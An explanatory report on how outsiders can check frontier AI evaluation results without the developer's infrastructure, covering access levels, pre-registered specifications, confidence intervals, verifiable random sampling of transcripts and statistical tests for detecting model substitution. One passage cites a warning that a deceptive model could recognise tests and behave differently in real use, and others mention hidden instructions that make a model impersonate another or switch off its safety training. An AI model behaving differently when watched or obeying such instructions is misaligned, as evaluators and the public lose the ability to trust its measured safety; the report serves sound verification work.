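# Checking AI Evaluation Results Without the Developer's Infrastructure, and Why No Method Is Yet Agreed

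## What an outsider has to take on trust in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a system built on one, used as evidence for a claim about what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier AI companies test their models for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Safety decisions depend on the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), these companies' safety policies require extra safeguards and a judgement about the remaining risk when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Forum is the developers' industry body, so this is their account of their own practice.

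A low score is therefore good news for the developer, which often runs the test on its own computers with its own staff and reports the result itself. Outsiders also run tests, but this depends on companies choosing to work with them, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted in July. Everyone else sees only the score and has to decide how much to trust it.

### How an evaluation produces a number

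Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks. Its staff first choose 200 exercises in which the model must break into a practice computer and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. They also decide that the company will treat the model as dangerous if it solves at least 10% of the exercises.

Next they choose a version of the model. A model in development has a series of checkpoints, which are snapshots from different points in its training. A checkpoint can have several variants, such as a "helpful-only" variant that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

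The model on its own only takes in and produces text, so the staff run it inside a harness, which is software that supplies the prompts, gives the model tools such as a command line, stores its memory and controls when it may retry. A better harness can raise the score considerably without any change to the model. Work on the harness and the prompts is part of elicitation, the effort to get the model's strongest possible performance.

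The model then attempts the tasks, and each run produces a transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions. A program searches the transcripts for the hidden strings and counts the successes. Finally, the company states in a published report that the model solved 12 of 200 tasks, or 6%, which is below the threshold of 10%. Somebody made a choice at every step, and a reader of the report can see few of those choices.

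### Three questions about one result

The result of 12 out of 200 is true only if three separate claims hold, and any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

One thing an outsider has to take on trust is model identity, meaning that the model tested is the one the claim is about. Suppose a company's staff carefully ran well-chosen tasks on a checkpoint from a month before release, and it solved 12. The company went on training, and the version that customers received would have solved 31. The score of 12 is correct, but for a version that nobody uses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may change significantly in the weeks before release, leaving outside evaluators with results for a model too different from the one deployed. This mistake is easy to make because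 the word "model" can cover many versions. The glossary of the European Union's safety rules for advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), allows for versions of the same model with different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), tools and safeguards.

Run integrity means that the staff carried out and scored the evaluation as they had specified, with nothing altered or left out. Suppose the model is the right one and the tasks are good, but the staff ran the whole set four times, got scores of 12, 19, 22 and 17, and published only the 12. Charnock and colleagues worry about developers who cherry-pick their high-performing runs, but in a test for danger a developer would be tempted to pick the lowest. The result could also be wrong without bad faith. If a network fault cut the model off from the practice computers in 25 of the tasks, the scoring program would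 record 25 failures. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who re-run a developer's tests often find subtle problems, including errors in the original implementation and biases in the scoring.

The last thing an outsider has to take on trust is validity, whether the score measures what the developer claims it measures. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, ask policymakers to compare what a developer claims with what the developer tested. Their example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people use to support inflated claims about reasoning. In the hacking example, the staff may have tested the right model exactly as planned, but the plan may have allowed only ten minutes per task, when a real attacker would have days. The Forum cautions that "capture the flag" exercises like these may measure puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill.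 The model may also have recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that is capable of deception and can tell a test from real use could look harmless in testing and behave differently in use. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator and made this point while arguing for deeper access.

Model identity and run integrity depend on which file the staff loaded, which runs took place and what the scoring program did. A good enough record of these events could settle both questions. Validity depends on whether the test result supports conclusions about the world, and a flawless record of a bad test does not make it valid. Official terms tend to obscure this difference. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires evaluations to have "internal validity", which covers sample size, leaks of test questions into training data and the inspection of transcripts. If a developer said its test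 had internal validity, an outsider would not know which of these anyone had checked.

### What outsiders receive today

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a reasonable guide to what a cooperative developer hands over. Independent experts drew up the voluntary code in a process with many stakeholders, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

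Under that chapter, the developer has to publish a summary of its report on each model only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary leaves out anything that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The AI Office, the EU body that receives the full reports, also gets the relevant results, an account of how the staff ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. For the hacking test, that could mean five transcripts out of 200. The Office can ask for more, but it still relies on the developer to draw the sample fairly.

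Outside evaluators also get to use the model. Researchers usually sort their access by depth:

- Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access opens part of the interior, for instance the probabilities the model gave to each possible next piece of text.
- White-box access opens all of it, including the activations, which are the numbers inside the model as it works. Some definitions also include the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make up the model itself.

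*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data and the developer's internal test results. When the paper appeared in January, any access beyond black-box was still highly limited and depended on the developer's discretion.

Charnock and colleagues argued the same month that an evaluator needs time and information about the model as well as depth. They combined the three into access levels, each of which includes the ones before it, and matched the levels to wording in the Code.

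| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only variants and the model's written reasoning | Mostly minimal: system prompt, topics kept out of training data, bare assertions about internal results | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds custom fine-tuning, output probabilities and control over sampling | Adds run-time settings and a detailed description of the developer's own evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
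| AL3 | Adds activations and other internals, and freer forms of fine-tuning | Adds the design of the harness, full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The match with the Code takes some interpretation. Its appendix on evaluations commits developers to giving evaluators "adequate" access, including access to the model's internals "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what the providers of such models accept as the best methods at a given time. The lowest standard, best practice, therefore depends largely on what developers already agree to do. Charnock and colleagues present the mapping as their own reading, expect it to change, and warn that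 meeting either of the two lower standards does not guarantee compliance.

In the table, an outsider needs AL3 access to read all 200 transcripts from the hacking test or to see how the harness worked. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week in 2025, although the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving the nonprofit METR employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers those agreements weaker than METR's.

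Deeper access helps more with some of the three questions than with others. An evaluator with black-box access can learn something about validity by setting new tasks or building a better harness. But the evaluator has to take the model's identity on trust, because the developer decides which model answers the prompts. Deeper access through the same kind of interface has the same weakness, because the model stays on the developer's servers.

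What an outsider has to trust also depends on the type of work. OpenAI sorts its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model. A review of methods can expose a badly designed test, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Re-running the test can catch those errors, but it may require a near-identical model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts, which the Forum says are often hard to get. Sometimes the evaluator has only the developer's word. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

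### Why each side holds things back

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. The Code that calls for giving evaluators access also calls for encrypting unreleased weights, keeping a registry of every copy and limiting who can reach them. Training details are valuable to competitors. Even output probabilities can reveal part of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Transcripts of dangerous-capability tests can contain dangerous material or show how to get round a safeguard. Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing all its safety information: some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

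Developers also have more self-interested reasons to limit what outsiders see. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks to a company if evidence of worrying behaviour gets out. An outsider who sees a blacked-out page cannot tell which reason explains it. The Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", which is a sensible security rule but doesn't settle who decides what is necessary.

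Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test items. If the 200 tasks or their solutions get into the next model's training data, that model can score well from memory, and the evaluator has to write new tasks. Test authors sometimes include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test and filter it out of their training data, but this works only if developers look for it. Black-box testing increases the risk because every item the evaluator sends passes through the developer's servers. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission, but the evaluator has no obvious way to confirm that they keep this promise and so has to trust them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the protection of evaluation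 data and verifiable audits among the field's unsolved technical problems.

### Full access, and the alternative

An evaluator with full access would have the weights of both the tested and the deployed model, the harness, the tasks, every transcript, the relevant training records, and enough time and computing power to repeat the work. They could then compare the two sets of weights, look for missing runs and try harder to elicit the model's capabilities. A repeat might still give 11 or 14 instead of 12, because models do not answer the same way every time. The evaluator would also still have to judge whether 200 practice break-ins are good evidence about real attacks.

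Giving an evaluator full access also does little for readers who don't have it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, opens with a notice that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions protected commercially sensitive information, and accepted that they make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Readers now have to trust METR instead of the developer, which is probably an improvement, but they still cannot check the results themselves.

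An output-based check would use only what the evaluation releases, such as answers, logs and scores, a mathematical proof, or a record signed by the hardware that ran the test. If such a check worked, the developer could keep its weights and training methods private and would not have to host anyone. Depending on the design, the evaluator could keep the test items secret and would need less goodwill from the developer. Third parties could repeat the check without relying on the developer or the evaluator.

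### Whose agreement is at issue

An outside check is useful only if people accept its result, and the acceptance of four groups matters. The first is developers, who hold the models and can refuse to take part. The Frontier Model Forum welcomes outside assessment "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work, never a replacement for it.

Evaluators and auditors such as METR and Apollo Research do the outside testing. Their reputation depends on independence, yet they cannot work without the developers' permission. This combination is a reason to count them separately from the industry.

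Governments write the rules and increasingly run tests themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one of the main public testers, thinks the science is too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. It could accept that the result of 12 out of 200 is genuine and still decline to call the model safe.

The fourth group is academics and civil society (charities, campaign groups and independent researchers who follow the industry). Unless a company invites them in, they work from the public report. They have the most to gain from a check that anyone can run, and a method that needs confidential files or a contract with the developer would be of little use to them.

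## What a specification must fix before outputs can be checked

An outsider who receives a score and 200 transcripts can compare them with the rules of the test only if someone wrote those rules into a specification before the results came in. If the specification leaves a choice open, the developer's staff can make that choice after seeing the score, and the files they release will look as if they had planned it in advance.

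Evaluators have not agreed on what a good specification contains. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) sorts the choices in a specification into four groups (tasks, metrics, run configuration and analysis plan) and treats any missing entry as a gap in the evidence that readers shouldn't fill by guessing.

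### The choices a specification has to settle

For the hacking test, a specification would need at least these entries:

| Item | What the specification could say | What can go wrong if it is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The version released to customers solves fewer than 10% of exercises of this kind, with ten minutes for each | The company picks whichever claim suits the score |
| Tasks | All 200 named exercises, or a random draw from a larger named pool | Staff drop exercises that the model solved |
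| System | The fingerprint of the model file, the variant, the active safeguards, the sampling settings | Staff test a weaker checkpoint, or a variant that refuses to try |
| Harness and budget | Code version, prompts, tools, time limit, retries | Staff use a poor harness or stop the model early |
| Runs | One run of all 200 exercises, or four runs with the mean reported | Staff repeat the test and publish the lowest score |
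| Exclusions | An attempt is void only if the log shows a network fault, and staff then repeat it once | Staff count faults as failures, or call unwelcome successes faults |
| Scoring | The program that looks for the hidden string, and a rule for strings found by a shortcut | Staff reclassify successes as cheating |
| Statistic and decision rule | The upper end of a 95% Wilson interval must be below 10% | Staff choose the calculation that gives a pass |

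The other entries depend on the claim. "The model solved 12 of these 200 exercises" covers only those exercises, while "The model solves fewer than 10% of exercises like these" covers a much larger pool, from which the 200 are a sample. A statistical report NIST published in February 2026 similarly separates accuracy on a benchmark from "generalized accuracy". Future Ethics, a lab that summarised the report, advises buyers of AI systems to ask whether a score generalises and how uncertain it is. A count of solved exercises cannot alone establish a claim about real attackers, which is broader still.

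A model's name isn't enough to identify the system. The same model can perform very differently depending on the provider and settings, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union issued through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its answers also vary at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so an outsider who repeats the test exactly will not get the same 200 transcripts.

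The choice of which attempts to exclude can decide a result even when the staff are honest. In the earlier case, a network fault spoils 25 attempts. If the staff count these as failures, the score is 12 out of 200, or 6%. If they exclude them, it is 12 out of 175, or 6.9%. If they repeat them and the model solves eight, the score is 20 out of 200, or 10%, which reaches the danger threshold.

The scoring rule can change how two models compare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about faulty virology experiments. The model had to pick one answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later required models to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. SecureBio published its recommended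 method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, but readers of the report could easily have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

Elicitation is harder to fit into a fixed plan because staff have to experiment with prompts and tools. The International Network recommends that they experiment on one set of tasks and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the tasks are used for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. The Network's guide covers simpler tests than the hacking exercises, but the Network expects many of its practices to carry over. Splitting the tasks makes the final test smaller. With 200 exercises, perhaps 50 would remain, and a score of 3 out of 50 is still 6% but is affected far more by chance than the same percentage on all 200.

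### Proving that the rules came first

A developer can show that it wrote the specification before the run by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint (hash) of the file, in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) says a commitment needs to be hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that nobody can later produce a different file that matches it. The developer can keep the specification secret during the test and release it afterwards, when anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

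This is already practical for small studies. *PROMPT* (2026), a study of prompts for medical AI, locked the prompts, random seeds, hypotheses and decision rules before calling the models, and deposited the hashes with the data.

Researchers can still change a plan after committing to it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), researchers fixed the hash of every file in an AI research system, planned five runs, and promised to report every run they started. After seeing three results, they amended the plan to count an earlier pilot as the first run. They disclosed the change, so readers can judge it. Without a dated plan, nobody outside the team could have known about the change.

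### Whether 12 out of 200 is under 10%

If the decision rule uses the score itself, the model passes because 6% is below 10%. But the 200 exercises are a sample, and another 200 would probably have given a different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

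The Wilson interval is a common choice for counts of successes. It contains every true rate at which the observed count would be unsurprising. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 out of 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If the rule requires the upper end to be below 10%, the model does not pass.

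Whether the model passes also depends on the formula. It would pass with the simple interval in introductory textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which runs from 2.7% to 9.3%. It would also pass with a one-sided Wilson limit, which allows for error in only one direction and is 9.4% at the same 95% confidence.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the simple formula's interval shrinks towards zero width as the score approaches 0% or 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), with 15 to 100 pass-or-fail scores per test, Wilson intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the t interval, a standard alternative.

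However, statistics can't settle how cautious the rule should be. Under a rule based on the score alone, a model passes with up to 19 successes, so one whose true rate is exactly 10%, which puts it in the dangerous group, would pass 47% of the time. The two-sided Wilson rule allows at most 11 successes, and the same model would pass less than 2% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 6% would fail 54% of the time under that rule. A developer and a campaign group could prefer different rules in good faith. More tasks would narrow the disagreement. With 60 successes in 1,000 tasks, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 7.6%.

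Chance also limits what an outsider can prove by repeating the test. If the true success rate is 6%, two properly conducted runs on fresh samples of 200 exercises will differ by ten or more successes about one time in twenty. An outsider who counted 21 successes would have a score above the threshold, but only weak evidence that the developer had misreported its count of 12.

### Choosing among several runs

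In the earlier example with four full runs (12, 19, 22 and 17), the lowest score is 6%, the mean is 8.75% and the highest is 11%. The staff could also count the exercises that the model solved at least once across the runs. That count must lie between 22 and 70, or 11% and 35%, depending on how much the successes overlap. It may be the most relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying. The International Network advises evaluators to combine attempts in the way that fits what they want to measure, and gives worst-case statistics as an example for risk assessment.

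Picking the lowest score can make a dangerous model look safe. A model that truly solves 12% of such exercises has about a 16% chance of scoring below 10% in one run of 200. If the staff publish only the lowest score from several runs, the chance rises to about 51% with four runs and about 83% with ten. These figures assume independent runs. Repeated runs on the same exercises usually vary less, because a model solves some exercises nearly every time and others almost never.

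If a developer runs an evaluation several times and publishes only the best run, an outsider who sees only that run can't detect the selection, because the transcripts are genuine and the scoring and arithmetic are correct. The specification has to state the number of runs, and the outsider also needs some reason to believe that no others took place.

### When the model never fails

For some tests, the ideal result is zero failures. A model that refuses all 200 harmful requests in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

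The limit for 200 requests is 1.5%. A model with that failure rate would comply with 15,000 out of a million such requests. The staff would need about 300,000 requests without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000.

The trials must also be independent. If the 200 requests are ten requests worded 20 ways each, the evidence may be closer to ten trials than to 200, and the limit for ten trials is about 26%. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers look for requests that work rather than picking them at random, so the failure rate they find could be much higher.

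### Opening a random sample of transcripts

Even with a complete specification, an outsider needs a way to check that the reported scores match the transcripts. The developer may be unwilling to release all 200, and if it chooses which ones to show, it can choose the harmless ones. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry that takes this choice away from the developer. They designed it mainly for auditing secret test questions. Applied to the hacking test, it would work like this:

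1. The staff put each transcript and its score in a file, add a random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and compute the file's hash.
2. They sign the list of 200 hashes, state that they will open 40 files, and send the list to several independent servers. Each server records the time and returns a signed receipt.
3. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds, releases a new number. A fixed formula uses it to select 40 of the 200 files.
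4. The developer releases those 40 files and their random strings. Anyone can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. A missing file counts as a failed check.
5. Outsiders grade the 40 transcripts again under the published scoring rule and compare the results with the reported scores.

An outsider could roll dice to pick the 40 files instead, but everyone else would have to trust that the outsider wasn't working with the developer. With the beacon, they need to trust only that not enough of its operators have colluded to control the number and that at least one of the required servers is honest.

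Suppose the model solved 22 exercises, but the staff marked ten of the successes as failures to get the score down to 12. The chance that all ten fall among the 160 unopened files, and so escape the check, is (160/200) × (159/199) × … × (151/191), or about 10%. Opening 40 files therefore gives about a 90% chance of catching at least one. Opening five, the minimum under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, would give only a 23% chance, even if the draw were fair.

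The check is weakest when a result is close to the threshold. If the model solved 20 exercises, the staff need to change only one score to report 19 and pass. Opening 40 files would catch that change 20% of the time, and the outsider would have to open 190 to be 95% sure of catching it. A penalty could make up for some of this weakness. By a formula from Karamuk and colleagues, a 20% chance of detection deters a developer that cares only about its average gain if the penalty is at least four times what it stands to gain by cheating.

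A dishonest developer could also prepare several lists of the same files in different orders, wait for the beacon to pick a sample from each, and publish only a list whose sample shows no problems. With five hidden attempts, the chance of escaping detection in the first example rises from 10% to about 41%. NoCherry counters this by having the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance. An honest server accepts only one list under that name, and outsiders later query the servers to find out which list they hold. This works only if the developer can't start again under another name.

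Committing to 100,000 items took a fifth of a second on a laptop, so computing time is not an obstacle. In 630 trials with three servers on a local test network and a live beacon, no two servers that accepted a list disagreed about which random number to use. Karamuk and colleagues did not test the system across a wide network, and nobody had yet used the current version in production.

The more serious limits arise because staff can fabricate or omit records before the commitment. The 90% figure assumes that an outsider who opens a falsified file will recognise it. This is likely if the transcript contains the hidden string and the staff scored it as a failure. But if the staff invented the whole transcript before hashing it, the file will match its hash and the new grade will match the old one. Staff can easily fake a failed break-in by using a weaker model to produce one. The check also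 does not reveal an earlier run that the staff never listed. Karamuk and colleagues write that sampling shows the quality of the committed items, "not that nothing was left out".

A good specification prevents some selective reporting. If the developer has committed to 200 named exercises before the run, the list of files must include one for each exercise, so its staff cannot drop the successes unnoticed. But they can still rehearse in private and commit to a specification only once they know the model will pass.

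### Public and secret test items

Outsiders can check more if the exercises are public. Anyone with access to the model can rerun them, look for errors in the answers and judge whether the exercises are relevant to real attacks. But public exercises can easily end up in training data, and filters that look for copied text may miss reworded versions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer could also train the model to fail or refuse those exercises.

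Secret items resist this, but the public then has to trust the people who hold them, because outsiders can't rerun the test or see whether the items are too easy, too hard or broken. A test author could use NoCherry to open a random sample of the items, but each opened item stops being secret. If every audit opens a fresh random 20% of the same set, about 67% of it will be public after five audits. Alternatively, the author can publish the hashes before the test and all the items afterwards. This proves that nobody changed the items, but it uses up the whole set.

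A mixed design keeps some of the advantages of both public and secret exercises. The author divides the exercises at random into a public half and a secret half of similar difficulty. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on those exercises. However, each half has fewer exercises, so the margin of error is wider.

Another option is to give the secret items to a neutral body. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that NIST has begun testing models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with image analysis. Participation is voluntary, and according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from so few tasks. Readers still can't inspect the items, but they can rely on an institution that isn't selling the model.

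### What better reporting can and cannot do

Several groups have tried to get more of the specification into published reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing the circumstances of an audit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), published a few months later, provides a checklist of 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological danger. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database that gathers existing results and flags missing information.

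| Scheme | Covers | What a complete entry lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Audits of AI systems in general | Who the auditors were, who chose and paid them, what access and time they had, whether anyone reviewed their work |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Whether the threshold came before the run, which model version the staff tested, how many tasks and runs they used, what result would have changed their conclusion |
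| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results of all kinds | Whether the settings needed for a rerun are available, who reported the score, whether different reports disagree |

STREAM comes closest to a specification for a test of dangerous capabilities. For full marks, a report must give the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and state whether the developer set them before or after the run. If the evaluators used only some of a test's items, the report must explain how they chose them.

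Published reports fall well short of all three schemes. Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Each of 16 criteria was met in part or in full by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. The missing information included example questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have overturned the company's conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies were not ignoring a standard they knew about.

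In Audit Cards, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on stating limitations (1.30) and much lower on describing the access and resources the evaluators had (0.35). They scored lowest (0.15) on "integrity", the paper's term for how the auditors were selected and paid.

Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score, and no entry linked to a plan registered in advance. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. Some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them into the project's database. The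 project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, covers a larger collection and lists 78% of results as missing a setting.

Developers could easily fill many of these gaps, but they would rather leave some open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserves in-depth methods for "trusted networks" and limits private datasets to private disclosure. Under that scheme, the public would never see a full specification of a biological test. STREAM allows such secrecy if an independent party, such as a government institute, sees the details and vouches for them in the report, which means readers have to trust that party.

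A complete report can also be false. The developer of the hacking model could write that its staff tested the released version, ran all 200 exercises once and excluded nothing. If the staff had in fact run the test four times on an older checkpoint, the report could still earn full marks for those entries. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the reporting, not the evaluation behind it, and Staufer and colleagues give full marks to a report that discloses that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. The detail does commit the developer to statements that a log, a former employee or a later investigation could contradict, whereas a report that gives only the figure of 6% contains much less to contradict.

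## Statistical experiments: can outputs show which model was tested?

In the hacking example, the 200 transcripts could be genuine but come from a month-old checkpoint that solved 12 exercises, when the released version would have solved 31. An outsider who has the transcripts, and perhaps a customer account with the developer, would like to tell from the text alone which model wrote them.

Asking a model to identify itself is not much use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times each. The answers gave the model's family and maker but nothing reliable about its size or version, and a hidden instruction to pose as Meta's Llama usually worked.

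Statistical tests do better. Most of them come from research on whether customers who rent a model get the one advertised. Companies rent out models through an API, which lets customers' software send prompts and receive answers, and a dishonest company can save money by running a cheaper model under the advertised name. A developer that tests one version and releases another raises the same statistical question.

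### Comparing two piles of answers

A language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce many answers, and different models produce them with different probabilities, even if either could have written any single answer. Statisticians call the task of comparing answers from a trusted copy of the model with answers from the suspect service, to decide whether both sets come from the same distribution, a two-sample problem.

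Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the question in this form and measured the distance between the piles with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two answers from the service, k is a similarity score and E means "the average of". The test compares only answers to the same prompt. If the same model produced both sets of answers, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero.

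For k, Gao and colleagues used a simple string kernel, a formula for the similarity of two texts. It counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose answers are four tokens long, and two answers match on average in three positions if they come from the same pile and in one if they come from different piles. The MMD is then 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4.

To find out whether an MMD of 4 is more than chance would produce, an auditor can use a permutation test. The auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new piles and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffles give 4 or more, the p-value is about 1%, and the original two piles probably came from different distributions.

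In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The changes included watermarks and several kinds of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The test detected the mildest kind, 16-bit storage, much less often. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. A month of further training would probably change the outputs more.

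Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each a particular model offered by a particular company) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. All the endpoints served Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the auditors could run their own trusted copies. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as some different models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

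### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

The MMD test sends the same prompts repeatedly, and a dishonest provider could notice the pattern and answer those prompts with the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary customer questions. It works as follows:

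1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times.
2. The trusted copy ranks every possible next token at each point in an answer, with 1 for the likeliest. The auditor takes the logarithm of the rank of each token that appears and averages these over the answer. A high score means that the trusted copy finds the answer surprising.
3. The auditor notes where the service's answer falls among the 100 others. If its score is higher than 73 of them, it gets 0.73.
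4. After 100 prompts, the auditor checks whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is simply one more draw and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures departures from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest fraction, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that fraction would fall if the spread were perfectly even.

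Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on quantised models. They varied the share of the service's answers that came from the quantised model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that reported a substitution at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
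| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit models, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit ones. Both did well when the researchers added a hidden instruction that switched off the model's safety training, and the rank-based test scored 0.858 to 0.895. An outsider could therefore notice some changes to a model's safeguards even if its weights stayed the same.

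### Missed substitutions and false alarms

Cai and colleagues tried the MMD test against providers that want to avoid detection. On smaller models with 8-bit quantisation, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms, even when every answer came from the quantised model. The test worked better on models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but its power fell to chance level when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version. The 77.4% in *Model Equality Testing* is a median over several kinds of change, some of them much cruder, so it is a poor guide to how well the test detects subtle ones.

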